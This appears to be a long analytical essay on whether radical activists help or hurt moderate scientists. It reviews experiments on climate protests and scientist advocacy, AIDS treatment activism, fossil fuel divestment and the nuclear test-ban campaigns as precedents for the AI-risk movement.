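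*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It covered four kinds of protest: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, and damage to infrastructure. There was no evidence that the extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people evenly between these four conditions and the control, each group had about 1,600 people, and a gain of 0.14 would almost certainly have shown up. This is the strongest evidence that the effect Simpson and colleagues found is not general.

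The effect may depend on how moderates respond to the radicals. In *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. Participants saw moderates who did this as less radical and identified with them more. In Gupta's game, distancing helps moderates because a government might repress them, but the Austrian result suggests that it can also win support from ordinary citizens, who have no power to repress them. However, the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without either distancing themselves from the radicals or endorsing them, so saying nothing may sometimes be enough.

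### Support for the cause

A moderate organization can become more popular without its cause becoming more popular. For AI risk, whether people take the danger seriously matters more than whether they like the professors who warn about it.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalized property. In five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. These results are compatible with the flank experiments, which Feinberg and Willer published with Simpson, because a group can damage its own standing while making another group look better. In the French experiment, extreme protests also made people less willing to join the climate movement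 and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests had larger effects.

Other studies found no such damage. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics did not change people's answers about eating less meat or about climate policy. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disapproved of mass obstruction by climate activists but supported the activists' demands as much as before. In the second experiment by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it than moderate protests did, although the activists themselves lost support.

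Most of these studies record what people say, but *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) measured donations. Its 1,907 British participants could earn up to £2 by counting zeros and, after reading a news report about a protest, donate some of it to a climate charity. Radical tactics were linked to lower donations only indirectly, by making the protest seem less acceptable and less effective. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence of harm.

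Disruptive protest reliably reduces support for the protesters. Its effect on support for their cause varies from study to study, and none of these experiments shows why. The effect may depend on how well established the cause is. Someone who has believed in climate change for years has less reason to change their mind because of a blocked road than someone who is hearing about a problem for the first time.

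### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is probably noise. An experiment with two conditions needs about 1,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.14. Dasch and colleagues compared about 300 people at a time, so they would have missed a gain of that size more often than not. Noise can't explain the French result, though.

The effect may depend more on the audience's politics. In the fracking experiment, people who sympathized with environmentalism supported the moderates more when the flank was violent, and unsympathetic people did not, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the British survey, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for climate policy among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among people who identified with it weakly. But Simpson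 and colleagues found the same flank effect among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The best evidence on politics comes from Germany, where a study of news coverage also followed the effect over time. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. The articles and comments covered Fridays for Future, which mostly organized authorized demonstrations, and Last Generation, which blocked traffic. A language model rated how favorable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ratings.

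Opinion of the moderate group, Fridays for Future, could have changed for many reasons unrelated to the radical group, Last Generation. Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore compared how that opinion changed after coverage of each group, and counted only the difference as a flank effect.

Over 30 days, the effect on readers depended on their politics. At left-leaning outlets, ten more articles about the radical group Last Generation raised the odds of a more favorable comment about the moderate group Fridays for Future by 7 percent, while ten more about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10 percent. At right-leaning outlets the pattern was reversed, and the odds fell by 5 percent after coverage of Last Generation and rose by 4 percent after coverage of Fridays for Future. The news articles showed a positive effect at both kinds of outlet, but only because Fridays for Future avoided a loss. Articles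 became less favorable to Fridays for Future after heavy coverage of that group, and stayed about the same after heavy coverage of Last Generation.

The benefits did not last. Over the longer run, total coverage of Last Generation brought the moderates no advantage in news articles or in right-leaning comments. In left-leaning comments the effect became negative, in that every 100 articles about Last Generation were associated with only a 7 percent rise in the odds of a more favorable comment, compared with 14 percent for every 100 about Fridays for Future. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, and this was not an experiment, but it is the only one of these studies that followed a flank effect for years.

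The effect may also depend on how people encounter the radical and moderate groups. Experimenters present them side by side, but Bechtoldt and colleagues point out that people often read about a single protest without seeing a moderate group. Without a moderate group for comparison, there can be no contrast effect.

The severity of the tactics could also matter. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen concluded in a 2025 research review that radical flanks usually either help or hurt moderates, and are more likely to hurt them when the radicals are violent. A harmful effect of violence is plausible outside the laboratory, where violence can bring repression and hostile news coverage. It does not fit the experiments very well, because the flanks that helped moderates in Simpson and colleagues' studies and in the catering study used or encouraged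 violence.

### What carries over to AI risk?

These results give little reason to think that the early subculture made the academics look moderate. The experiments are more relevant to recent AI protest groups, which at least use protest tactics.

The subculture used no radical tactics that could make moderates look better by contrast, and in the experiments a radical agenda did little or nothing for moderates. If the subculture's beliefs worked differently from an agenda, a prediction that sounds absurd could have made a professor's milder version look sensible, or it could have made the whole subject look foolish. But a related paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, so a group could have radical tactics just because of how it writes.

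The audience was also different. The participants were members of the public, saying how they felt about groups they would never have to deal with. An AI researcher who takes AI risk seriously may have to defend that view to colleagues, referees and employers, which makes guilt by association more damaging. Researchers also have the training to judge an argument directly. Simpson and colleagues suggested that tactics outweigh agendas especially for the general public, which leaves open the possibility that specialists pay more attention to what a group believes. And if it is mainly sympathetic audiences that reward moderates, as the German comments suggest, the subculture would have helped the academics most with people already inclined to worry about AI and least with skeptical researchers.

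Timing is also a reason to doubt that contrast occurred with AI risk. In the experiments, people read about the moderates a few minutes after the radicals. But many of the people who had heard of the AI risk subculture in the early 2000s did not hear a prominent professor make a similar argument until a decade later. They had years to form an impression of the subject before the moderates arrived, which is close to the situation in which Simpson and colleagues would expect assimilation.

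The radicals and moderates in AI risk were also not clearly separate. The Austrian moderates gained by distancing themselves from the radicals, while the anti-fracking moderates, who shared a past with the radicals, gained little. Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky, and an AI researcher who knew this might reasonably have seen them as colleagues who agreed about the main point. Bostrom's Oxford position would then have done less to distinguish him from Yudkowsky. Social Change Lab cautions that a positive effect may be most likely in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals and moderates apart, and AI risk was a very small movement until well into the 2010s.

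These studies concern how an audience perceives two groups it already knows about. They don't measure what may have been the subculture's largest effect, which was to introduce AI risk to some people who would not otherwise have heard of it. Nearly everyone in the climate studies already knew about climate change, and the flank experiments usually compared one group of activists with another that had the same cause. The studies therefore can't show how much difference it makes when a group is the first to raise a subject.

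## How do activists and scientists divide the work of making a claim credible?

Unlike a flank effect, a division of labor can work on an audience that has never heard of the radicals, as long as one group passes something useful to the other, such as an argument, a recruit, evidence or an introduction. Activists are usually better placed to raise a subject early on. They can spend years on a subject that has no journals, grants or jobs, colleagues who find it silly can't block their promotion, and they can take recruits without qualifications. Scientists have standing with outsiders, can produce evidence that other experts accept, and sit on the committees that governments consult. Some people do both kinds of work, but scientists who campaign have less time for research and may lose some of the standing that made their campaigning useful.

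Suppose an official takes a warning seriously only after hearing about it and finding it believable. Activists and scientists can then complement each other, because activists are good at getting a warning heard and scientists are good at making it believable.

| Who gives the warning | Chance the official hears it | Chance the official believes it once heard | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists only | 60% | 10% | 6% |
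| Scientists only | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Both groups | 60% | 50% | 30% |

If the official would never have heard the warning with both groups absent, the complementarity formula gives 30 − 6 − 10 + 0 = 14 percentage points.

The official may also trust the scientists less because of the activists. The pair does better than the scientists alone only while the chance that the official believes the scientists stays above 10/60, or about 17 percent. The scientists would have to lose two-thirds of their persuasiveness by association before the activists became a net burden. But the activists add nothing in this example if the scientists can reach 60 percent of officials by themselves, so activists help most while a subject is obscure.

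### Theories of how a claim gains acceptance

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a professional network with authoritative expertise that bears on policy. Haas (1992) argued that officials who face complex technical problems turn to such networks because they are uncertain. The specialists explain cause and effect, help governments work out their interests, frame the issue for debate and propose policies. If Haas is right, a claim should gain credibility with officials when they don't know what to do and recognized experts back it. Activists might make officials feel that they need advice, but the experts would give it.

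Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research covered only groups of scientists and single cases. Such research can't show whether people without credentials could do the same job, because it leaves them out. The experts don't have to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American network behind nuclear arms control consisted of several factions with common rivals.

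Haas's account begins with experts who already hold a view. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain how new views take hold among experts. Their theory covers organized efforts to change a field by promoting ideas or methods that most of its members would dispute. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the field's direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has funding, jobs and prestige, has places where it can stay in contact with potential recruits, and frames its ideas to fit the concerns of people in the field.

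The AI risk subculture took an interest in this theory. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Frickel for *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary but not enough, and ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. The theory came from case studies rather than a systematic sample of movements, and its claims are about what is "more likely", so few single cases could refute them. Still, it clearly implies that outsiders need dissatisfied insiders with high status.

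The social psychologist Serge Moscovici gives a small group with no status a larger role. In a 1969 experiment with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, he placed two accomplices in groups with four ordinary participants and asked everyone to name the color of 36 blue slides. When the accomplices called every slide green, the participants also said "green" about 8 percent of the time. When the accomplices said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the figure was about 1 percent.

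Moscovici thought that a minority that keeps giving the same unpopular answer looks certain of it, so other people begin to wonder whether they have missed something. If this carries over to science, repeating the same argument for years is useful in itself. But the effect was small, at three slides out of 36, and the participants' careers did not depend on their answers.

### AIDS treatment activists

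These theories disagree most about people who want a say in science but have no credentials. American AIDS activists were one such group, and they got a say. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Epstein (1995) studied the "treatment activists" among them, who concentrated on how researchers tested drugs and belonged to organizations such as ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and San Francisco's Project Inform.

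In the mid-1980s these activists wanted quick access to experimental drugs. They set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven treatments and directed most of their anger at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decided what patients could take. By the late 1980s they had realized that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned their attention to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials.

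Protests at FDA headquarters in 1988 and NIH headquarters in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people. Epstein thinks demonstrations like these helped make officials listen. But activists needed to understand the science to explain what was wrong with a drug trial's entry rules, so some of them set out to learn it.

Mark Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing scripts for a film company when he discovered ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for the group's members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers from her first meeting and read it about ten times before it made sense. She concluded that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing.

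Researchers noticed the improvement. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first lecture to his group was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but said Harrington became an important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists. According to Epstein, once activists could talk about the science, researchers felt bound by their own norms to consider the activists' arguments on their merits.

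The activists also had influence because researchers needed patients. A trial fails if too few people enroll or if those who enroll ignore the rules. The activists persuaded researchers that they spoke for the patients, and Epstein describes the relationship as symbiotic, since the activists also wanted the trials to go ahead. It is less clear whether they did speak for patients, as one former activist told Epstein that she had only ever represented other activists.

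AIDS activists also looked for reforms that would make trials fairer and more informative. Early AIDS trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men. The activists argued that everyone affected by the disease, including women, minorities and people who injected drugs, should have an equal chance of getting experimental treatment. Some biostatisticians supported them on scientific grounds, because a trial of one narrow group may not show how a drug will work in other patients.

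Another of their arguments came from medicine itself. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones. Fastidious trials use very similar patients to get a clean result. Pragmatic trials accept the messiness of ordinary medical practice, because they are meant to help doctors and patients choose a treatment. A Yale ethicist described the distinction in a 1986 book, and John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, passed it on to his readers in 1988.

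Unlike Feinstein, the activists could add knowledge of how strict trial rules affected people with AIDS. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug that he hoped would save his sight, but he was ineligible because he had already taken another drug for the same infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials or broke the rules once they were in, so rules meant to produce clean data were making some of the data worse.

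AIDS activists won support for clinical trials with broader entry criteria and more varied participants, who could take other medicines during the trial. They became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and they published in scientific journals. Their efforts also led to a broader official definition of AIDS that covered conditions affecting women with HIV.

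Haas's theory fits this case only if an epistemic community can include self-taught members. Frickel and Gross's theory fits better because Feinstein was a high-status critic of the usual practice, the activists regularly met researchers at conferences and on committees, and they framed their case around something researchers wanted, trials that patients would join and complete. Moscovici's emphasis on consistency fits less well. Persistence helped get the activists into discussions with researchers, but they then negotiated, and some of them changed their minds. As hopes of a quick cure faded, several leading activists moved closer to the fastidious view because they wanted hard data on whether the drugs worked.

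That shift caused conflict inside the movement. Some activists accused the experts among them of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent. Others resented how much more access white men had to officials and leading scientists. These tensions contributed to splits in AIDS organizations in several cities.

The activists probably benefited from both a flank effect and a division of labor. They could summon hundreds or thousands of angry demonstrators, which gave officials a reason to negotiate, much as the threat of protests did with Staples. Their knowledge of the science let them ask for specific changes. It's hard to see how the threat of protest or scientific knowledge alone could have changed the design of trials, which suggests that the two were complementary. However, Epstein had no similar movement with only one of them to compare.

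The activists also had advantages that few movements share. Gay communities already had organizations, money and political influence, and many of their members were doctors, scientists or other professionals. Medicine is more open to outside scrutiny than most sciences. Members of the AI risk subculture also taught themselves, but AI researchers didn't need their cooperation to run experiments.

### Fossil fuel divestment

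In the campaign for fossil fuel divestment, people with much more standing than the activists took up their demands and expressed them in different words. The environmental writer Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone* in 2012. 350.org, the climate group he had founded, then organized students to press their universities to sell their holdings in fossil fuel companies. Other climate campaigners had argued for limits on carbon across all industries without treating any one of them as the enemy, but 350.org openly wanted to stigmatize the fossil fuel industry. The campaign achieved little financially. After five years, only a limited number of institutions had divested, and the major companies' share prices showed little effect.

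Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked instead for an effect on public debate. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, they collected about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published from 2011 to 2015, and used text-analysis software to draw a network map of the main people and issues. Issues nearer the center of the map were getting more mainstream coverage. Over the period, the centrality scores of traditionally liberal climate issues rose by an average of 97 percent, and the score for a carbon tax rose by 134 percent.

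In The Conversation, Schifeling and Hoffman explained how a moral demand had turned into a financial one. "Stranded assets" are investments that lose their value early, such as oil reserves that a company can't sell because governments have limited emissions. "Unburnable carbon" is fuel that has to stay in the ground. Both terms have radical implications for oil companies, but they belong to the language of financial risk. A fund manager who doesn't care whether an oil company is moral may care a great deal whether its reserves are worth what it claims. *The Economist*, *Fortune* and Bloomberg discussed these ideas, and investors, insurance companies and the Governor of the Bank of England joined in spreading them.

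The financial argument predated the campaign. Carbon Tracker, a think tank in London, had published a report called *Unburnable Carbon* in 2011, and McKibben's article used its figures. In this division of labor, analysts supplied the evidence, activists gave it publicity and a target, and people in finance gave it standing.

Schifeling and Hoffman found that Naomi Klein had much less effect on the debate than McKibben. Her book *This Changes Everything* blamed capitalism itself for climate change, and they suggest that a position can be too extreme to influence the mainstream. Another possible reason is that nobody in finance could act on Klein's demand to abolish capitalism as part of their job, whereas a pension fund manager could sell oil shares. The comparison is also uneven, because McKibben had an organization and students on many campuses, while the study measured the influence of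 Klein's book.

Schifeling and Hoffman call the whole process a radical flank effect. They illustrate it with a 1970s remark by Russell Train, the second head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who thanked God for David Brower, the combative first executive director of the Sierra Club, because "He makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable." The remark is good evidence of how a moderate felt about the contrast with Brower, but weaker evidence of what anyone else thought of the moderates. The spread of "stranded assets" doesn't depend on contrast, because central bankers sound respectable without being compared to student protesters.

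The newspaper study shows that coverage changed during the campaign, but not that the campaign caused the change. Governments were also preparing for the December 2015 Paris climate conference, and the Environmental Protection Agency was working on new rules for power plants. Either could have brought carbon taxes and carbon pollution into the news. A marginal issue's score can also double without the issue becoming very prominent, and newspapers may discuss an idea more without anyone finding it more convincing.

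The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate of Extremes* was much more critical of McKibben's strategy, arguing that he and his allies risked deepening political polarization, dividing moderates from liberals, and alienating labor unions and business. This is compatible with the newspaper results, because an idea can move to the center of a debate while the two sides move further apart.

### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

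Movements would have less reason to leave campaigning to activists if scientists could campaign without losing credibility. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries want scientists to engage more in society and policymaking. But someone can want this and still trust an outspoken scientist less, so researchers have used experiments to test whether speaking out reduces trust.

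John Kotcher and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether advocacy harms scientists' credibility in 2014 and published it in 2017. A co-author describes it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of Dr. Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one Facebook post by him. Only some of the posts advocated a policy. Advocacy generally didn't harm Wilson's credibility or trust in climate scientists as a group. The exception was a post in favor of nuclear power, which suggests that the policy mattered more than a scientist's advocacy itself.

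In a Dutch experiment, advocacy slightly raised a scientist's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, an invented professor only explained the science. In the other, he also urged readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale in every condition, and slightly higher for the professor who advocated, mainly because readers thought him more sensitive. Readers of his advice were no more inclined to change their gardens. This was an easy test because the advice was uncontroversial, yet there were still signs that readers who worried less about climate change found the advocate less credible.

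Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist joined the protest in some versions, only endorsed it in others, and did not appear in the rest. Readers trusted the scientist who joined at least as much as the one who only endorsed the protest, and neither joining nor endorsing reduced trust in environmental scientists generally. But the scientist's involvement had no effect on opposition to drilling or on donations to climate groups, and there was no clear sign that it increased support for the activists.

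But a scientist who endorses a protest has already taken a side, so that experiment can't show what the scientist would have lost by staying out of it. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) compared activist and neutral scientists in two American experiments. In the first, 491 people read about a scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians, and about another who explained research to the public as a neutral expert. The activist scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the neutral scientist 5.65. People agreed with both about equally.

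The second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist arrested for blocking trains with one who taught classes and organized lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 on average, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. This gap of about half a standard deviation is much larger than the loss of credibility from going to rallies. Participants who read about the arrest also trusted the scientist's whole field less (5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52) and were less inclined to take environmental action. The losses were larger among people who already had little trust in science.

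Everyone in these two experiments rated both scientists, one after the other, which may have increased the difference between the ratings. Dablander and colleagues, by contrast, showed each person only one version of the article. Civil disobedience lowered trust in the arrested scientist's findings, but they still scored well above the middle of the scale.

Scientists also seem to lose credibility when they express partisan views. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate fictional academics with different political affiliations. The politically neutral academics were the most credible. Stronger political posts reduced credibility more, particularly among people with opposing views.

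*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the kind of advocacy and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* adds that the reviewers found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines credibility. Even so, the experiments suggest a rough way to divide the work. Scientists can speak in favor of widely accepted policies with little loss of credibility. Getting arrested seems to damage their credibility, and on Dablander and colleagues' evidence it adds little to what other protesters would have done for the cause anyway.

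Apart from the journalists, the participants in these experiments were members of the public, who rarely decide whether a scientist gets a job or a grant. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates scientists' fear of losing credibility with the public from their fear that colleagues will doubt their ability to produce objective knowledge. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a survey in which 29 percent of scientists said they engaged in advocacy and 58 percent said they were willing to. Van Sebille and colleagues also list possible reprimands from employers and peers among the barriers to advocacy.

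None of these experiments tests whether colleagues punish scientists for advocacy. If they do, the penalty is probably heaviest when the field doesn't yet regard the subject as legitimate, because the scientist then has to defend the subject as well as a policy. A climate scientist who calls for lower emissions is at least working on a problem that colleagues accept. A young computer scientist who warned about AI risk in the early 2000s would not have had that protection, while a self-taught writer at the Singularity Institute had no academic career to lose.

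## Did radicals and scientists help each other in the campaigns against nuclear weapons?

Physicists who warned about nuclear weapons also had careers to lose, but nobody could tell them the weapons were imaginary, because atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The campaigns against nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the warnings about AI, because experts spoke out against a technology their own field had made, and activists without their standing worked on the same cause. Scientists and activists tried to stop nuclear testing between 1954 and 1963, and the whole arms race in the 1980s.

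### Evidence about fallout

Nuclear testing became a public issue because of fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion scatters. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes the events that alarmed people. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began appearing in wheat and milk.

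Well-known scientists warned about nuclear weapons early. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed a few days before his death. Nine other people signed it, most of them Nobel laureates. The signers asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, which took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences let Soviet and Western scientists talk in private.

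Eaton openly favored friendlier relations with the Soviet Union, and the organizers came to worry that taking his money would give people the wrong impression of them. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 1960 that the organizers had raised most of the money for one conference from other sources and had declined even Eaton's clerical help with the next, in Moscow.

The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1954, campaigned in public. In 1957 he and two other professors, Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, each drafted a petition against nuclear testing, and together they chose Pauling's. In Academy of Achievement's *Linus Pauling*, he recalled mailing it to 25 scientists, who all signed it, and then sending hundreds of copies with the help of his wife, students and colleagues. According to the National Library of Medicine, the petition received more than 2,000 positive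 replies within ten days, and in January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations another petition with 9,235 signatures from around the world. President Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence".

Many scientists were wary of Pauling too. *Outspoken Scientist* (Allison, 1960), a profile in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted 11,021 signatures on his petition but noted that very few outstanding scientists with knowledge of the dangers had signed. Some of Pauling's colleagues thought mass petitions were useless, and many thought that a scientist who backed utopian solutions lost influence. Pauling had about as much scientific standing as anyone can have, yet his colleagues treated him a little like a radical, which shows that credentials don't guarantee that other experts will see someone as moderate.

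The baby tooth survey in St. Louis depended on parents to supply the teeth and on scientists to measure the strontium-90 in them. The body treats strontium much like calcium and stores it in growing bones and teeth, so a child's baby teeth show how much strontium-90 the child has absorbed. From late 1958, a citizens' committee that Commoner had helped found asked parents to send in the teeth their children lost. Hundreds of thousands arrived over the next decade or so. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed rising levels of strontium-90.

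### Crowds and access

The main moderate group in the United States was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, helped found it in 1957. It began with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans, as the historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *Looking Back*. Some of the pacifists who helped start SANE also started the more radical Committee for Non-Violent Action that year. In 1958 the committee sent a small boat, the *Golden Rule*, toward the American test zone in the Pacific, and the authorities arrested the crew in Hawaii.

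Britain had a similar pair of groups. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, became known for its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Russell, its president, resigned in 1960 and helped launch the Committee of 100, which organized mass sit-downs. Police arrested more than 1,300 people at one in Trafalgar Square in September 1961.

Evidence that these radicals made the moderates look better is hard to find. The Committee of 100 did not yet exist when Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union halted testing in 1958. Wittner's account of the 1963 test ban treaty credits SANE and Cousins without mentioning the Committee for Non-Violent Action. The division of labor is easier to document. Scientists measured the fallout and explained its dangers, SANE and similar groups mobilized the public, and Cousins had access to politicians.

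### SANE's purge

Opponents tried to discredit SANE by linking it to communism rather than to civil disobedience. In 1958 Time's *The Atom* described Pauling, SANE's best-known scientist, as a longtime supporter of communist fronts. The magazine cited the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged communists. Pauling's name gave SANE scientific authority but also exposed it to guilt by association.

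In May 1960 SANE held its first large rally, at Madison Square Garden in New York. The program listed the union leader Walter Reuther, the singer Harry Belafonte and Alf Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate. Six days before the rally, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee questioned one of its organizers at a hearing where it considered allegations that communists had planned the event. The subcommittee published the hearing as *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960).

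SANE responded with a purge. The Harvard Crimson's *Back Sane Against Eastland* reports that the national committee ended the charters of its New York groups that November and replaced them with neighborhood committees. Cousins said SANE barred communists and anyone else not free to judge other countries by the standards they applied to the United States.

The purge did not end the attacks. Senator James Eastland, who chaired the subcommittee, made further charges after SANE had replaced the New York groups. H. Stuart Hughes, a Harvard historian and SANE sponsor, thought the subcommittee wanted to discredit the whole peace movement. If he was right, the subcommittee had no reason to acknowledge that SANE had expelled anyone.

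SANE also became weaker. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, blames the hearings and the loss of prominent members, but also the 1963 treaty, which calmed fears of fallout, and a later split over the Vietnam War. It is hard to say how much the purge contributed.

In Gupta's game, distancing helps moderates when it makes an outside actor more willing to concede. The Senate subcommittee had nothing to concede, but the White House did. In 1962 and 1963 President Kennedy relied on Cousins as a go-between with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He might not have taken that risk with the head of a group that openly admitted communists. The purge may therefore have helped SANE with the president while reducing its support among its own activists.

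Another group, Women Strike for Peace, refused to distance itself from communists and did well. The House Un-American Activities Committee's *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963) records three days of hearings on the group in December 1962. One witness would not bar communists from the group, and a *New York Times* headline listed by New Histories mentions applause and laughter at her answers. Jewish Currents' *Bella Abzug and Women Strike for Peace* concludes that the women won in public opinion. The comparison with SANE is imperfect because fear of communism had eased a little by then and the women presented themselves as mothers worried about their children's milk.

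### Why did the 1963 treaty happen?

The best evidence that protest influenced governments comes from 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the political losses from testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2016), an American official who worked on disarmament also remembered pressure that year to stop atmospheric tests, with big demonstrations in England and smaller ones in the United States.

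The three governments stopped testing late that year, partly because of public pressure. The protests had not died down by 1961, but they could not keep the Soviet Union from resuming tests that year, or the other two governments from following soon after.

The missile crisis of October 1962 made a treaty more urgent. Kennedy already favored one, so Cousins did not have to persuade him. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956 because he believed it would keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

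Cousins did help with a dispute over inspections. American negotiators wanted to inspect suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union, in case they were secret underground tests. Khrushchev thought the Americans would accept two to four inspections a year, and got his colleagues to agree to two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Cousins visited him in April 1963 at Kennedy's request, and after six hours Khrushchev accepted that there had been an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and drafted material for it. Kennedy gave the speech on June 10, and negotiators reached agreement on July 25.

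The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. This avoided the dispute over inspections, so ease of verification explains its terms well. But it also ended the tests that produced most of the fallout, as one would expect if public fear had driven the treaty. We therefore can't tell from the terms whether verification or public fear mattered more.

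The movement's success had limits. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* describes a dramatic decline in antinuclear activism from the mid-1960s, partly because people believed, after the treaty and with better relations between the superpowers, that the crisis was over. Testing continued underground. One private group counted 925 underground tests by the two superpowers between the treaty and 1985.

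### The Freeze and the Reagan administration

In the early 1980s the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982. All three authors are physicists who took part in the talks between Soviet and American scientists.

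Doctors described nuclear war as a medical disaster. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War grew out of a friendship between two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of the Soviet Union. Its history on the Nobel Prize website, *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, reports more than 145,000 members in 40 countries. *Dr. Muller and the IPPNW* quotes two sociologists who thought this framing was one of the most overlooked explanations for the decade's activism.

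In December 1983, five other scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, offered a new reason to fear nuclear war. Their calculations, published in *Science*, suggested that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill the planet, a result they called nuclear winter. Some later models predicted milder cooling. Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 1994 interview, cited in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, that he had known about the nuclear winter report when he took charge of the Soviet arsenal in 1985.

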